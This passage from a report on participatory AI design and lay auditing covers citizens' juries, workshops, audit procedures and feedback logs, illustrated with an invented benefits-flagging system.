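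Lay people also differ in their cultural knowledge. One of the AI-generated images in the Hawaii workshops misrepresented an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Participants in one workshop had never heard of the object. In another, a Native Hawaiian participant said that many new teachers from the mainland would use the picture without questioning it. A majority vote among all 22 teachers could have approved the image. Zhao, Cha and colleagues conclude that an audit tool should give more weight to people with the relevant cultural knowledge, while still letting newcomers take part and learn.

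For the benefits system, it would be safer to have claimants meet on their own and list their points before they join caseworkers and developers to draw up a second list. The organisers can then compare the two. If the claimants' main points are missing from the second list and nobody can remember an argument against them, the joint session probably silenced people instead of persuading them.

### Choosing exercises

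An exercise should produce the kind of answer the department needs. Card sorting produces a ranking. Rating several scenarios shows where people want stricter rules. In Geneva, for example, perceived risk peaked when AI prioritised patients, but demand for transparency was higher for diagnosis and highest for treatment. Neither exercise produces many new ideas. A drawing exercise or a card toolkit with "What if?" prompts, like the one described earlier, works better for that.

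The teachers in Hawaii did two kinds of drawing exercise. In the first two workshops, they sketched as many tools for spotting problematic AI output as they could in eight to ten minutes. In the other two, different teachers formed groups of two or three, chose one of the earlier ideas and drew it as a storyboard. Each storyboard had to show what a teacher was using AI for, what kind of misrepresentation worried her, and what the tool would have to reveal before she decided whether to use the AI. Because different people did each exercise, at different stages, we can't tell which works better.

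Participants in the last workshop proposed a tool that would show who wrote a source and who had taught that author. They explained that a Hawaiian proverb can have several legitimate interpretations, so a reader needs to know whose interpretation it is. An ordinary fact-checker assumes one right answer. An outsider would be unlikely to think of the tool the participants proposed.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that began with a practical task instead of a talk. The 12 participants were psychology researchers and computer science students with experience of grading. They met in four groups of three, for two sessions of two hours. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Although their task was to oversee the system, most of them started regrading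 the answers themselves. Afterwards they called this inefficient, and one said, "I reverted to old habits".

They would probably not have predicted this in a discussion, and it changed what they designed. In the second session, the groups made paper mock-ups of a screen for overseers. All four found ways to sort or group the answers so that an overseer could concentrate on important ones, such as those in tests that a student had only just failed. Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each mark because it would tempt people to regrade everything.

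Starting a workshop with the task works when participants already know what a right answer looks like, as graders and caseworkers do. Caseworkers designing a screen that shows fraud flags should therefore begin with a stack of real files. Claimants have no such task, but they could start with a letter telling someone that her payments have stopped and mark whatever they can't understand or check.

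The mock-ups also show the risk of building whatever participants ask for. One group wanted an animated penguin that would dance or smile at good answers. Another added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers, but the students who wrote those answers were not in the room and might have objected. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that a human-like assistant could make overseers rely on the AI too much. They did not test whether any of the designs helps people find errors. A department could test this with deliberately planted errors before it builds one.

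### Recording disagreement and handing over the result

In the last Geneva workshop, eight subgroups discussed the proposals and gave each an agreed score: 0 for unacceptable, 1 for needing rework, 2 for satisfactory. Because an average can hide a serious objection, the organisers accepted a proposal only if its average was at least 1.5 and the subgroups largely agreed. For example, a proposal that seven subgroups scored 2 and one scored 0 would still average 1.75. The organisers marked 44 of the 151 proposals for further discussion because the average was high but the subgroups' scores varied widely. Another 26 needed rework, and participants rejected two.

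This is a good rule, but it can't detect disagreement inside a subgroup. If four colleagues outvoted a patient, the agreed score doesn't show her view. Private votes before the discussion would have recorded it, and a line for reasons would have let her explain it. The subgroups were also short of time, with about 24 seconds per proposal if each went through all 151 in the hour.

Organisers should also record who wrote the proposals. The Geneva team drafted 147 and participants added four. The team drafted none on AI's environmental impact, which participants had ranked last, and describes this absence as a finding. But the absence partly reflects the team's drafting choices, since participants can vote only on proposals that someone has written.

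In Hawaii, the groups disagreed about who should run a shared database of faulty AI output. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. Zhao, Cha and colleagues report all three positions. A summary saying that teachers want "community control" would have been vague enough for everyone to accept, but it would not have helped anyone decide who should run the database.

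A list of 79 accepted proposals is still hard for a busy department to use. It needs to know which to carry out first, and popularity is a poor guide. In Geneva, participants gave low priority to a general description of how a system works but found the proposals for providing one highly acceptable, perhaps because they asked little of anyone. For each proposal, the handover should state:

- the change, and the use of the system to which it applies
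- the problem it is meant to solve, preferably in a participant's own words
- how many people supported it, who objected and why
- the official who will reply, and by what date

The last item depends on who makes the final decision, which is covered in the section on getting feedback acted on. If the organisers can't fill it in, nobody is obliged to read the report they hand over.

### When a citizens' jury suits better

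Co-design depends on detailed knowledge of a job or a situation. When the question is what a whole community will accept, a citizens' jury is often the better choice. The organisers select a few dozen residents who together resemble the population. Over several days, the jurors hear evidence, question the speakers, deliberate and answer a set question. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, for example, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) asked a jury of Brussels residents to consider an AI system for distributing electricity during brownouts. Any household could lose power, so no single group of users could speak for everyone.

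*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The jurors considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions "even if that results in less accurate decisions". The organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants. The jurors roughly matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and views on automated decisions. Each juror received £500 for five days, plus £25 for expenses.

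Jurors first heard and questioned expert witnesses. On the third and fourth days they considered four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and a decision in criminal justice. For each, they met in small groups to discuss the merits of three imaginary systems and then voted anonymously.

| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
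|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' preference between accuracy and explanation depended on the setting. For a stroke or a transplant, they thought a correct decision mattered more than knowing the reasons. They thought a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, they wanted people to be able to challenge a biased decision. An ordinary survey can easily miss these differences. Van der Veer and colleagues cite one in which 88% of physicians preferred AI that explains itself, but nobody had asked whether they would give up any accuracy for it.

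The question put to the jury assumed that better explanations mean lower accuracy. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to offer a clear choice, not to match real systems, and van der Veer and colleagues note that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. A city should therefore ask its supplier whether its system involves this trade-off before asking a jury to resolve it.

Proposals from a panel asked a broad question can guide a parliament, but they are too general for a benefits office that needs an answer about its own system. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* brought together 40 randomly selected people in French-speaking Switzerland, who produced 20 proposals on governing AI. Ryan (2025) reports in *Citizens' jury recommends transparency and patient choice around AI use* that an Irish jury of 24 people made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare.

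Juries are also expensive. Payments to the British jurors alone came to £18,900. And a jury that resembles the population may include few of the people a system affects. If one adult in 25 receives a benefit, a random jury of 25 has a 36% chance of including no recipients. Organisers could reserve seats for claimants or call some as witnesses. If the question is how to word a letter or which facts a system should use, co-design with claimants will be cheaper and better informed.

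### Who picks the speakers

Jurors usually know little about the subject when they arrive, so whoever chooses the speakers may also determine the verdict. *Yes, The Government Should Tax Soft Drinks* reports that the organisers of an Australian jury on childhood obesity recruited expert witnesses from their own professional networks. The jury supported taxing soft drinks. The speakers may have been fair and the verdict right, but an opponent of the tax would have had little reason to accept it.

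The same doubt applies to Australia's 2023 national jury on AI in healthcare. In *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026) checked the jury against 77 criteria and found evidence that it met 67. The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, and support for AI also rose. Good teaching could produce both changes, but so could enthusiastic speakers. The organisers had not told jurors who selected the evidence, and those who selected it had not publicly declared their interests. Frost and colleagues report these failings openly, although three of the four evaluators had helped to run the jury.

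One safeguard is to tell jurors which speakers are there to argue a case. *Commercial use of health data* describes a British jury whose organisers divided witnesses into impartial and partial ones and gave each a written brief. Even so, one of the "impartial" witnesses was director of public engagement at a programme, and the jurors heard about that programme's plans for using data. Another safeguard is outside review. In *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy*, an external academic and a member of an advisory group checked the agenda for balance beforehand. Members of the research team answered questions about their own project but did not act as expert witnesses.

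Independent review of jury materials can miss an imbalance in the choice of witnesses. Three independent reviewers examined all the materials for the juries in Manchester and Coventry. Yet in the two medical cases jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while in the other two they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts but not from a rejected applicant or a defendant. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how jurors weighed accuracy against explanation, so the choice of witnesses may account for part of the difference between jurors' preferences in medicine and in other fields.

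Nor does agreement between two juries settle the matter if both hear the same speakers, as these did. It shows that the result is repeatable, and any slant in the evidence would be repeated along with it. (The juries did not always agree, either. On recruitment, Manchester split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one.)

Organisers can measure the speakers' influence by polling jurors more often. A South Korean jury on insurance for dental implants voted three times, including once before the start and once between the morning presentations and the afternoon discussion, according to *Public Preferences in Resource Allocation for Insurance Coverage of Dental Implant Service*. If most of the change comes during the presentations, organisers have reason to review their choice of speakers. The votes don't show whether the speakers informed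 or misled the jurors, because good evidence should also change minds.

A stricter test would be to run two juries on the same question and have different people choose the speakers for each. For the benefits system, the department could draw up one list and a claimants' association the other, with both juries receiving the same factual briefing. If the verdicts agreed, it would be hard to attribute them to the choice of speakers. If they differed, the committee could compare the evidence each jury found decisive and ask the other side to answer it. This would double the cost, so it makes sense only for a decision that will affect many people for years. A smaller panel can at least let each side name one speaker and the participants choose a third.

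## Audits carried out by people without AI expertise

A citizens' jury decides what kind of system a community would accept, but someone still has to check whether the system the city buys matches that decision. In a participatory audit, people without AI expertise do at least part of the checking.

### The steps of an audit

An audit of the benefits system would have six steps. The last column reflects how lay auditors have coped in recent studies.

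| Step | In the benefits example | What lay auditors can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the system's purpose | The system picks applications for investigation | Question the description, but the department has to write it |
| 2. List possible harms and benefits | A wrongful flag delays rent money; a correct one saves public money | Mostly manage alone |
| 3. Choose a measure for each | The share of sound applications that the system flags, by group | Need help |
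| 4. Test the system | Calculate that share from last year's applications | Manage alone with a chatbot or search engine; need help if the test requires data |
| 5. Judge the result against a standard | No group's share may be more than a quarter above the average | Decide what is acceptable, once someone has explained the measure |
| 6. Report | Send the department findings it can check | Need a template, and often an editor |

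The panel should agree on the standard before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to settle for whatever the system achieves.

Versions of this procedure exist for beginners. *Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) adapts what expert auditors do for high-school pupils, who examine a system from the outside. How much a panel can test depends on its access to the system. In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson therefore offer a branching diagram in which auditors first establish whether the system predicts something or generates content, and then whether they have full, partial or no access to its workings. A panel with full access could have someone recalculate the benefits system's error rates, while one with no access could still submit made-up applications and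 compare the answers. The diagram replaces the word "harm" with "event", meaning anything the system sets off that may affect someone. Auditors rate each event for likelihood, size, and whether it is good or bad.

The diagram comes from Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), a British project involving seven universities and led by Glasgow. PHAWM has also released a free online workbench, described in the University of Sheffield's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy*. The organisation that starts the audit explains its system in everyday language and invites users and affected people to take part. Each participant identifies impacts, creates measures for them, and passes or fails the system against their own criteria. The organisation then collects the results and can draw up an action plan.

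This arrangement is practical, but it lets an organisation choose who audits its own system. A benefits office could reduce the problem by asking a claimants' association to fill half the places.

### Two Scottish health systems

For *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues (2026) held workshops on two systems that make predictions about people's health. Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission (SPARRA) estimates how likely a person is to need emergency hospital care within the next year. The health service uses it, and its monthly scores cover about 80% of people in Scotland, according to Responsible AI UK's *PHAWM*. The School Attachment Monitor (SAM) is a prototype that analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand a child's bond with a parent or other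 carer.

The 17 participants were patient representatives, teachers and parents, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026). Their tasks were to identify possible impacts, decide how to measure them, and suggest how auditing tools might work. They found potential problems easily, including some that the developers did not seem to have considered. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues also report that participants named impacts missing from researchers' current taxonomies (classified lists) of AI harm. These gaps are a reason to ask people for their concerns before showing them a list, especially as a list of sample questions changed what people asked in the employment and wristband study. However, an impact missing from a taxonomy isn't necessarily important, or new to the developers.

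Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) describe three two-hour workshops on SPARRA in more detail in *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*. They chose 12 of 96 applicants, gave priority to people from marginalised groups, and paid £40 per session. Nine of the 12 attended the last workshop. In the first workshop, participants charted whom SPARRA would affect and whether the effect would be good or bad. In the second, they rated seven harms for likelihood and impact and tried to devise measures. In the third, they worked out what the screens of an auditing tool should contain.

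The harm they ranked highest was that patients with poor access to resources might get inaccurate scores and therefore be diagnosed late. They took a long time to find a measure for it. They proposed comparing these patients' average score with everyone else's, using income or employment status to identify the patients. SPARRA's data contain neither, so nobody could have run the test.

The proposed measure also has a flaw that more data would not fix. In an invented example, 200 in every 1,000 patients with poor access need emergency care within the year, compared with 100 in every 1,000 others. If the system gives both groups an average risk of 10%, it passes the participants' test, although it predicts only half the emergencies in the group with poor access. If it gives the correct averages of 20% and 10%, it fails. It would be better to compare the number of emergencies the system predicts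 in each group with the number that occur, as a statistician working with the participants could quickly have pointed out.

Help of this kind seems to work. Eva Fringi, one of the study's two first authors, says participants responded well to step-by-step prompts and to examples of measures from earlier audits. Nobody has yet reported whether the measures participants chose with this help were sound.

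Participants also wanted to record benefits, although the researchers had set out to find harms. Participants felt constrained by having to mark each aspect as passed or failed, and asked for a third option for impacts that fit neither. An audit report should keep that option separate from "not tested". If a panel drops a harm because the data to measure it don't exist, the system looks safer than it is. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues suggest including these data gaps in the audit's feedback, since developers may have to collect more data. For SPARRA, this could mean linking health records to income, and some patients might reasonably object.

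### A planted fault in a search engine

Search engines are easier to test than risk scores, because anyone can type in a query. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, asked 21 people to audit a search engine they had set up to search Wikipedia. Each person attended one of three two-and-a-half-hour workshops and received £40. Participants did not need to know anything about AI, but the researchers recruited them through a university campus. Many were students or researchers, and one was a software engineer.

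Participants first searched for "famous doctor" with a system that only matches keywords, and got poor results. They then repeated the search with an AI system that reorders the first hundred keyword results by meaning. On a standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, the keyword system scored 0.09 and the AI system scored 1. Participants also preferred the AI system, but one wrote, "All dead? All men?", a concern that the measure does not capture. Others raised the time people waste on irrelevant results and the lack of any way to report harmful ones.

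A third version added filters and a setting that automatically evened out representation. One participant compared such features to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". The comparison was apt, because the AI system ranks only the first hundred keyword results. If a woman doctor is not among them, no later adjustment to the ranking can bring her to the top.

The last task contained a seeded error, like those used to test caseworkers. Participants searched for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to a biography of Helen Keaney, which moved it from 17th place into the top five. Participants saw only five results, yet they at first accepted the list as genuine. They became suspicious only after facilitators prompted them several times to look at individual results. Even then, one suspected that the AI had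 invented the result and another thought it was a publicity stunt.

Rezk and colleagues think participants had come to trust the AI system because it did well in the earlier tasks. That is plausible, but every group did the tasks in the same order, and nobody saw the altered list first. Participants might also have been tired or unaware that rankings can be manipulated, and either might explain the result equally well. The test also lacked an unaltered list for comparison, and after several prompts to look harder, people would probably find something odd in that too.

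Organisers should tell auditors beforehand what kinds of fault are possible, including deliberate manipulation. Auditors don't have to explain what they find. "This biography has nothing to do with painkillers" is a useful report even if the auditor's theory about the cause is wrong.

### Tools that guide auditors

The WeAudit system helps ordinary users audit AI image generators. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes users alternating between investigating and deliberating through six activities: exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying. For instance, a user might request pictures of a benefit claimant and notice that they all show young mothers. She would then consider whom this could hurt, write it up, and let other auditors try to confirm it. WeAudit also shows users worked examples and what other people have tried.

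In a field study lasting several weeks, users found subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. AI practitioners, who would have to deal with the users' reports, found them actionable and were interested in using them in their regular evaluations. That is a good sign, but interest does not guarantee that the failures will be fixed, and getting organisations to respond to feedback is a separate problem.

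Park and colleagues adapted WeAudit's procedure and added AI agents. One agent suggested what to try, another pointed out possible failures, and a third drafted the report. In the experiment, 71 people tried to provoke failures in AI shopping assistants, both with and without the agents' help. The average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with help. Individual auditors also tried a wider range of attacks, though the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next.

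However, the auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change. This is a serious drawback, because Park and colleagues argue that whether an answer is harmful depends on who asked and what that person will do with it. Lay people are there to make that judgement, and if they approve whatever the agent proposes, the audit is in effect automated. As a simple precaution, auditors could record their own verdict before they see the agent's. Organisers could also plant some false alarms among the agent's suggestions and count how many the auditors reject.

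Park and colleagues then showed the results to four responsible AI practitioners, who wanted more than a summary of failures. They wanted to know what the auditors had covered, since a list of ten failures means little if readers don't know whether the auditors asked about medicines or only about shoes. They needed the exact steps that led to each failure so that they could repeat them after a fix. They also wanted someone to evaluate the auditing agents.

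### How lay auditors weigh risks

An audit involves both tests and judgements about what matters. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people assess 13 scenarios in which a government used an algorithm to inform its decisions. Eric, a fictional social worker, first showed the participants how to audit a hiring system by drawing on his work with people in insecure housing.

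The participants rated some systems as riskier than others, and their ratings agreed with experts' earlier judgements of how severe the risks were. They applied a similar idea of fairness across cases but adjusted it to the circumstances. Jackson and colleagues conclude that good auditors expose conflicts between values as well as detecting errors.

The study is good evidence that lay people do not judge at random, but weaker evidence on whether they can find faults, because participants assessed descriptions and did not test working systems. Eric, a compassionate man who reasons from values and experience, may also have influenced them, since Jackson and colleagues found that participants reasoned the same way. Agreement with experts is also an odd measure of success for people who are supposed to see what experts miss. It would have been useful to examine the cases where participants and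 experts disagreed and find out who had the better argument.

Another finding was that participants who recognised a bias did not necessarily make it a priority for the system's design. A panel could therefore discuss unfairness to single parents at length and then send the department a list of requests about the layout of the letter. To avoid this, anyone planning an audit can include a question on the report form about what should change for each problem the panel has found.

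### From a complaint to a report an engineer can use

Developers can do little with a vague finding. In the example of a companion chatbot, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) treats "mental health" as too broad a risk for developers to act on, but "sycophantic relationships with the companion" as specific enough to suggest a remedy, such as prompts that make the user pause and reflect.

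In the benefits audit, suppose a claimant says, "The system is unfair to people like me." (The case and its figures are invented.) A facilitator asks when it last happened. The system flagged her for undeclared income in January and May, although she had declared all her wages. Her employer pays her €300 every Friday. A caseworker on the panel checks a calendar and sees that both months had five Fridays. The complaint is now a testable claim that the system wrongly flags people with weekly wages in months with five paydays.

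An engineer helps the panel to prepare 20 pairs of made-up applications and run them on a copy of the system. The two applications in each pair describe the same household with the same yearly wage, but one applicant gets paid weekly and the other monthly. Before the test, the panel decides that this difference should change the result in no more than one pair out of 20. It runs the test for May, and then for April, which had only four Fridays. The report reads:

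| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Flagging system, version 3.2, test copy, 9 June 2026 |
| Input | Pair 7, May. Application A: one adult, one child, declared wage €300 a week, five payments on record. Application B: same household, declared wage €1,300 a month, one payment on record |
| Expected result | The same for A and B |
| Actual result | Flag for undeclared income on A, no flag on B |
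| How often | May: flags on 18 of 20 weekly-paid applicants and 2 of 20 monthly-paid. April: 2 of 20 in each group |
| Standard | At most 1 pair in 20 may differ. Failed: at least 16 pairs differed in May |
| Consequence | Payments stop during the investigation, and one panel member fell behind with her rent |
| Not known | The number of real claimants affected, and the cause. The system may assume four paydays in every month |

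The April results show that weekly pay alone does not cause the problem. All 40 applications should go with the report, including those where nothing went wrong, so that an engineer can rerun them in a few minutes and again after the repair. Although the claimant could not have built this test, the engineer would have had little reason to think of a fifth payday.

### Objections and replies

The groups in these studies were small, and their members had volunteered. *Queering the Audits* (2026), on AI harms to queer communities, relied on 16 people from a single conference who had technical backgrounds in AI and only 30 minutes for their analysis. Defenders of lay audits can answer that audits look for faults, so they don't need a representative sample as an opinion poll does. If an engineer can reproduce the payday fault, it doesn't matter that only one claimant noticed it.

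That answer works for faults the panel finds but not for those it misses. If one person in 20 would recognise a certain harm, a random panel of 17 has a 42% chance of including no such person. A small panel's failure to find faults is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

False alarms are a neglected problem. Rezk and colleagues count how often each theme came up in their workshops, but these counts don't show how many of the concerns were justified. If a panel sends in 40 complaints and only ten describe real faults, an engineer who spends half a day on each will spend 15 days on complaints that don't. Engineers may then give the next panel's report less attention. Jackson and colleagues' view of auditing suggests a partial defence of such panels, since a concern about values can't be a false alarm in the ordinary sense. People can reasonably disagree about whether a list of famous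 doctors should include more women. But whether an AI system invented a search result is a question of fact, and audits should record how often such claims turn out to be wrong.

The main argument for audits by lay people is that they find things experts overlook. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, note that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) adds that expert audits can fail when the auditors lack the cultural knowledge or experience to know where to look. Such auditors could miss errors like the misdrawn bamboo stamp in the Hawaiian workshops run by Zhao and colleagues.

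The best evidence on audits by people without AI expertise comes from IndieLabel, a tool that Lam and colleagues built to let lay people audit Perspective API, a widely used system that rates how toxic a text is. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the lay auditors found the problems that experts had already discovered, as well as biases that nobody had flagged before. This is encouraging, but it compares a new audit with experts' earlier findings. Experts given the new tool and a few more hours might also have found the additional biases. *Queering the Audits* acknowledges that it made no comparison with a non-participatory audit and so cannot show that its method finds harms that technical audits miss.

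SPARRA would suit a comparison of expert and lay audits because experts have already found bias in it, though its detailed data are not public. A fair trial would give an expert team and a lay panel the same access and the same number of hours. The organisers would plant some faults in the system and check whether any other reported faults were real. Rezk and colleagues present lay audits as a complement to expert ones, so the most useful result would be the number of real faults that only the lay panel found, which would measure how much lay audits add.

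Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026) warn in *Participatory AI & Social Justice* that participation is often short-term and consultative, and can even disguise hidden labour. The Eticas Foundation, which favours community-led audits, objects that many audits by users shift the burden onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to investigate and build a case. Park and colleagues note that auditors may also see harmful content and sometimes have to invent it.

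Organisers can partly answer this criticism by paying people. The SPARRA workshops paid £20 an hour and the search workshops £16. But users who report faults to a company on their own initiative usually get nothing, and paying people does not give them the technical help they lack. When a city buys a system, it could budget for auditors' hourly pay and a few days of an analyst's time.

Patrizia Di Campli San Vito has suggested that participatory auditing could also become a "selling point" for companies, because vetting by a diverse range of people makes an application much safer and more reliable. The evidence does not yet support that claim. In the search workshops, people overlooked a manipulated result in a list of five. PHAWM is also working towards a certification framework. Any certificate should state what the auditors tested, what they could not test, and which of their findings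 the supplier chose not to act on.

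## Getting feedback acted on

A department can receive a precise report from a lay panel, reproduce the result and still change nothing. Whether it acts depends largely on matters settled before the panel meets, such as who will read the report and whether those people can still change the plan.

The finding that the benefits system wrongly flags people who have five paydays in a month may not lead to a correction. If the panel reports it after the city has signed a three-year contract, the supplier may charge for the change. The report may go to a communications officer who has no say over the software. A summary for managers may shorten the finding to "concerns about fairness", which is too vague for an engineer to fix. If the department bought the system to look tough on fraud, a correction that lowers the number of flags will seem like a setback.

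Technology companies have similar trouble. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* reports interviews with 12 practitioners from nine companies who had involved users in testing AI products. Seven found it hard to turn users' reports into something they could act on. All 12 said they needed clear figures to persuade managers and colleagues. A product manager told one practitioner who could offer only "a complex story" that this was "distracting and counterproductive". Eight said companies put some users' complaints ahead of others'.

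Counting complaints is a poor way to supply the figures, because a serious fault may be visible to only a few people. A test that anyone can repeat, like the panel's 20 pairs of applications, gives managers a number that doesn't depend on how many people complained.

### Whom developers involve, and when

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with what developers do. They analysed guidance from 29 organisations outside the private sector, 26 of which recommended involving people as a way to spread decision-making power. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Only 11% of those surveyed gave letting people affected by the system have a say in it as a reason for involving them. The most common reason, given by 58%, was to understand people's needs.

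Typical users took part in 58% of the projects. Only 11% of practitioners had involved affected people who did not use the system, although 32% said that their system affected such people. Even if all of the 11% belonged to the 32%, about two-thirds of the practitioners whose systems affected non-users had not involved any. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said that their system affected it. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it, but the test could have missed a moderate difference because only about 14 of the 130 practitioners had involved affected non-users.

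The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which usually come after developers have settled what a system is for. Eight of the ten interviewees confirmed that most outside involvement came late. None had worked out a system's purpose with users or affected people. Nearly all had received it from their own managers or a client's, and only three had used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing. A caseworker consulted that late can still get changes to the interface, such as a bigger button, but is unlikely to change what the system predicts.

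Eight interviewees said that what they learned from people could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

The survey covered mostly men in the United Kingdom, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from a platform that pays research participants. The recruitment notices mentioned stakeholder involvement, so they probably attracted people who cared about it, and practice elsewhere may be worse. Kallina and colleagues suggest a mandatory assessment at the start of development, in which developers would report how they agreed on the system's purpose with affected people. A city is in a better position than these practitioners because it is the customer, so it could ask for the same report in its call for bids without waiting for a law.

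### From being consulted to deciding

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about urban planning, arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder. As *The urban right to AI* (2026) explains, the ladder measures how much power people have, not how many attend. On the lowest rungs, officials manage dissent. In the middle, they invite feedback but still make every decision themselves, and at the top they share authority or hand it over.

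*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar scale for AI. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Degree | What participants do | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Claimants answer a survey about the letter that announces an investigation |
| Include | Discuss options that others have drawn up | A panel compares three limits on wrongful flags proposed by the department |
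| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Claimants and developers draft rules on which household facts the system may use, and the department chooses |
| Own | Shape the procedure and make the decision | Claimants decide how to review the system and whether the city uses it |

Delgado and colleagues applied the scale to 80 research papers about AI projects that used participatory methods. Most fell at the consulting end. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, but only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Eight let them influence the model itself, for example by discussing the threshold at which it makes a positive decision. In the benefits system, that threshold determines how many people get flagged. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 cases. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

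No project let participants rule out AI. This partly reflects how the researchers found the papers, since organisers who decided against using AI after a workshop would be unlikely to publish a paper about designing an AI system. But the search method can't explain why so few projects let people influence the purpose of a system that did go ahead.

Delgado and colleagues recommend deciding for each project how much say participants will have, and over what. They don't argue that every project should hand over control. A city could leave the wording of letters to claimants, draft the rules on household facts with them, and only consult them about opening hours.

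### A log of what happened to each comment

*FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a template for recording what developers did with the feedback they received. The log starts with the state of the system before the feedback and ends with its final state. Each record in between covers whom the developers asked, why and how they asked them, and what they heard. It also lists the changes the developers considered, where and when in development each would be made, why they chose it, and how it affected performance metrics. Developers must also justify any decision to do nothing.

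The template recommends trying changes one at a time where possible. In its worked example, a system for recognising vehicles had to reach 50% accuracy on a set of difficult images but reached only 34%. Neither of two changes was enough alone, but together they raised accuracy to 55%. A log with only the final figure would not have shown that the system needed both.

The invented entry below follows up the payday report. It extends the template with a deadline for a written reply and space for the panel to answer.

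| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Version 3.2. In the May test, it flags 18 of 20 weekly-paid applicants and 2 of 20 monthly-paid |
| Source | Residents' panel, which tested a copy of the system on 9 June 2026 at the department's request |
| Feedback, 12 June | Weekly-paid people get wrongful flags in months with five paydays. The panel asks the department to correct the system, reopen the January and May cases, and pause income flags on weekly-paid people until the correction |
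| Who must reply | Head of benefits, in writing, by 26 June |
| Reply, 19 June | Correction: yes. Reopening: yes. Pause: no, because June has only four Fridays |
| Panel's answer, 22 June | June has five Mondays and five Tuesdays, and some employers pay on those days |
| Revised reply, 24 June | Pause: yes, from today |
| Changes considered | (a) Warn caseworkers: quick, but the wrongful flags continue. (b) Count the actual paydays in each month instead of assuming four: chosen |
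| Change made | (b), in version 3.3, in use from 1 July |
| Effect in the test | May: flags on 2 of 20 in each group, and no pair differs. The system still catches 14 of 20 planted cases of undeclared second jobs, as before |
| Effect in use | Income flags on people paid on Fridays: 17 of 19 in May, 2 of 21 in July, which also had five Fridays |
| Still open | 9 of 31 reopened cases. The supplier repeats the test with every new version |

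The department's reason for refusing the pause sounds sensible, and it would probably have gone unchallenged in a meeting. The written reply decided the outcome because somebody could check the reason against a calendar. Planting cases of undeclared jobs tests whether the supplier has simply made the system flag fewer people.

Keeping such a log takes work. Barker and colleagues interviewed three practitioners, who expected one person to be responsible for each log. Two thought it might be a nuisance for that person to chase colleagues for their entries. A small department could write full entries for requests to change something and a single line for everything else. It is unknown whether logs lead to more feedback being acted on. The published examples show only that practitioners can fill in the template.

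A correction can also disappear in a later update, and by then the panel may have disbanded. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) therefore proposes a "Participation Ledger" that links each contribution to a change and to a test that anyone can repeat on later versions. Mushkani examined documents from four participatory urban planning projects. Three sets gave only a partial account of which contributions had led to which changes, and the fourth gave none. The ledger has not yet had a long trial in a public service, and Mushkani warns that organisations might focus on filling in its fields instead of sharing power.

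### Objections that don't fit the form

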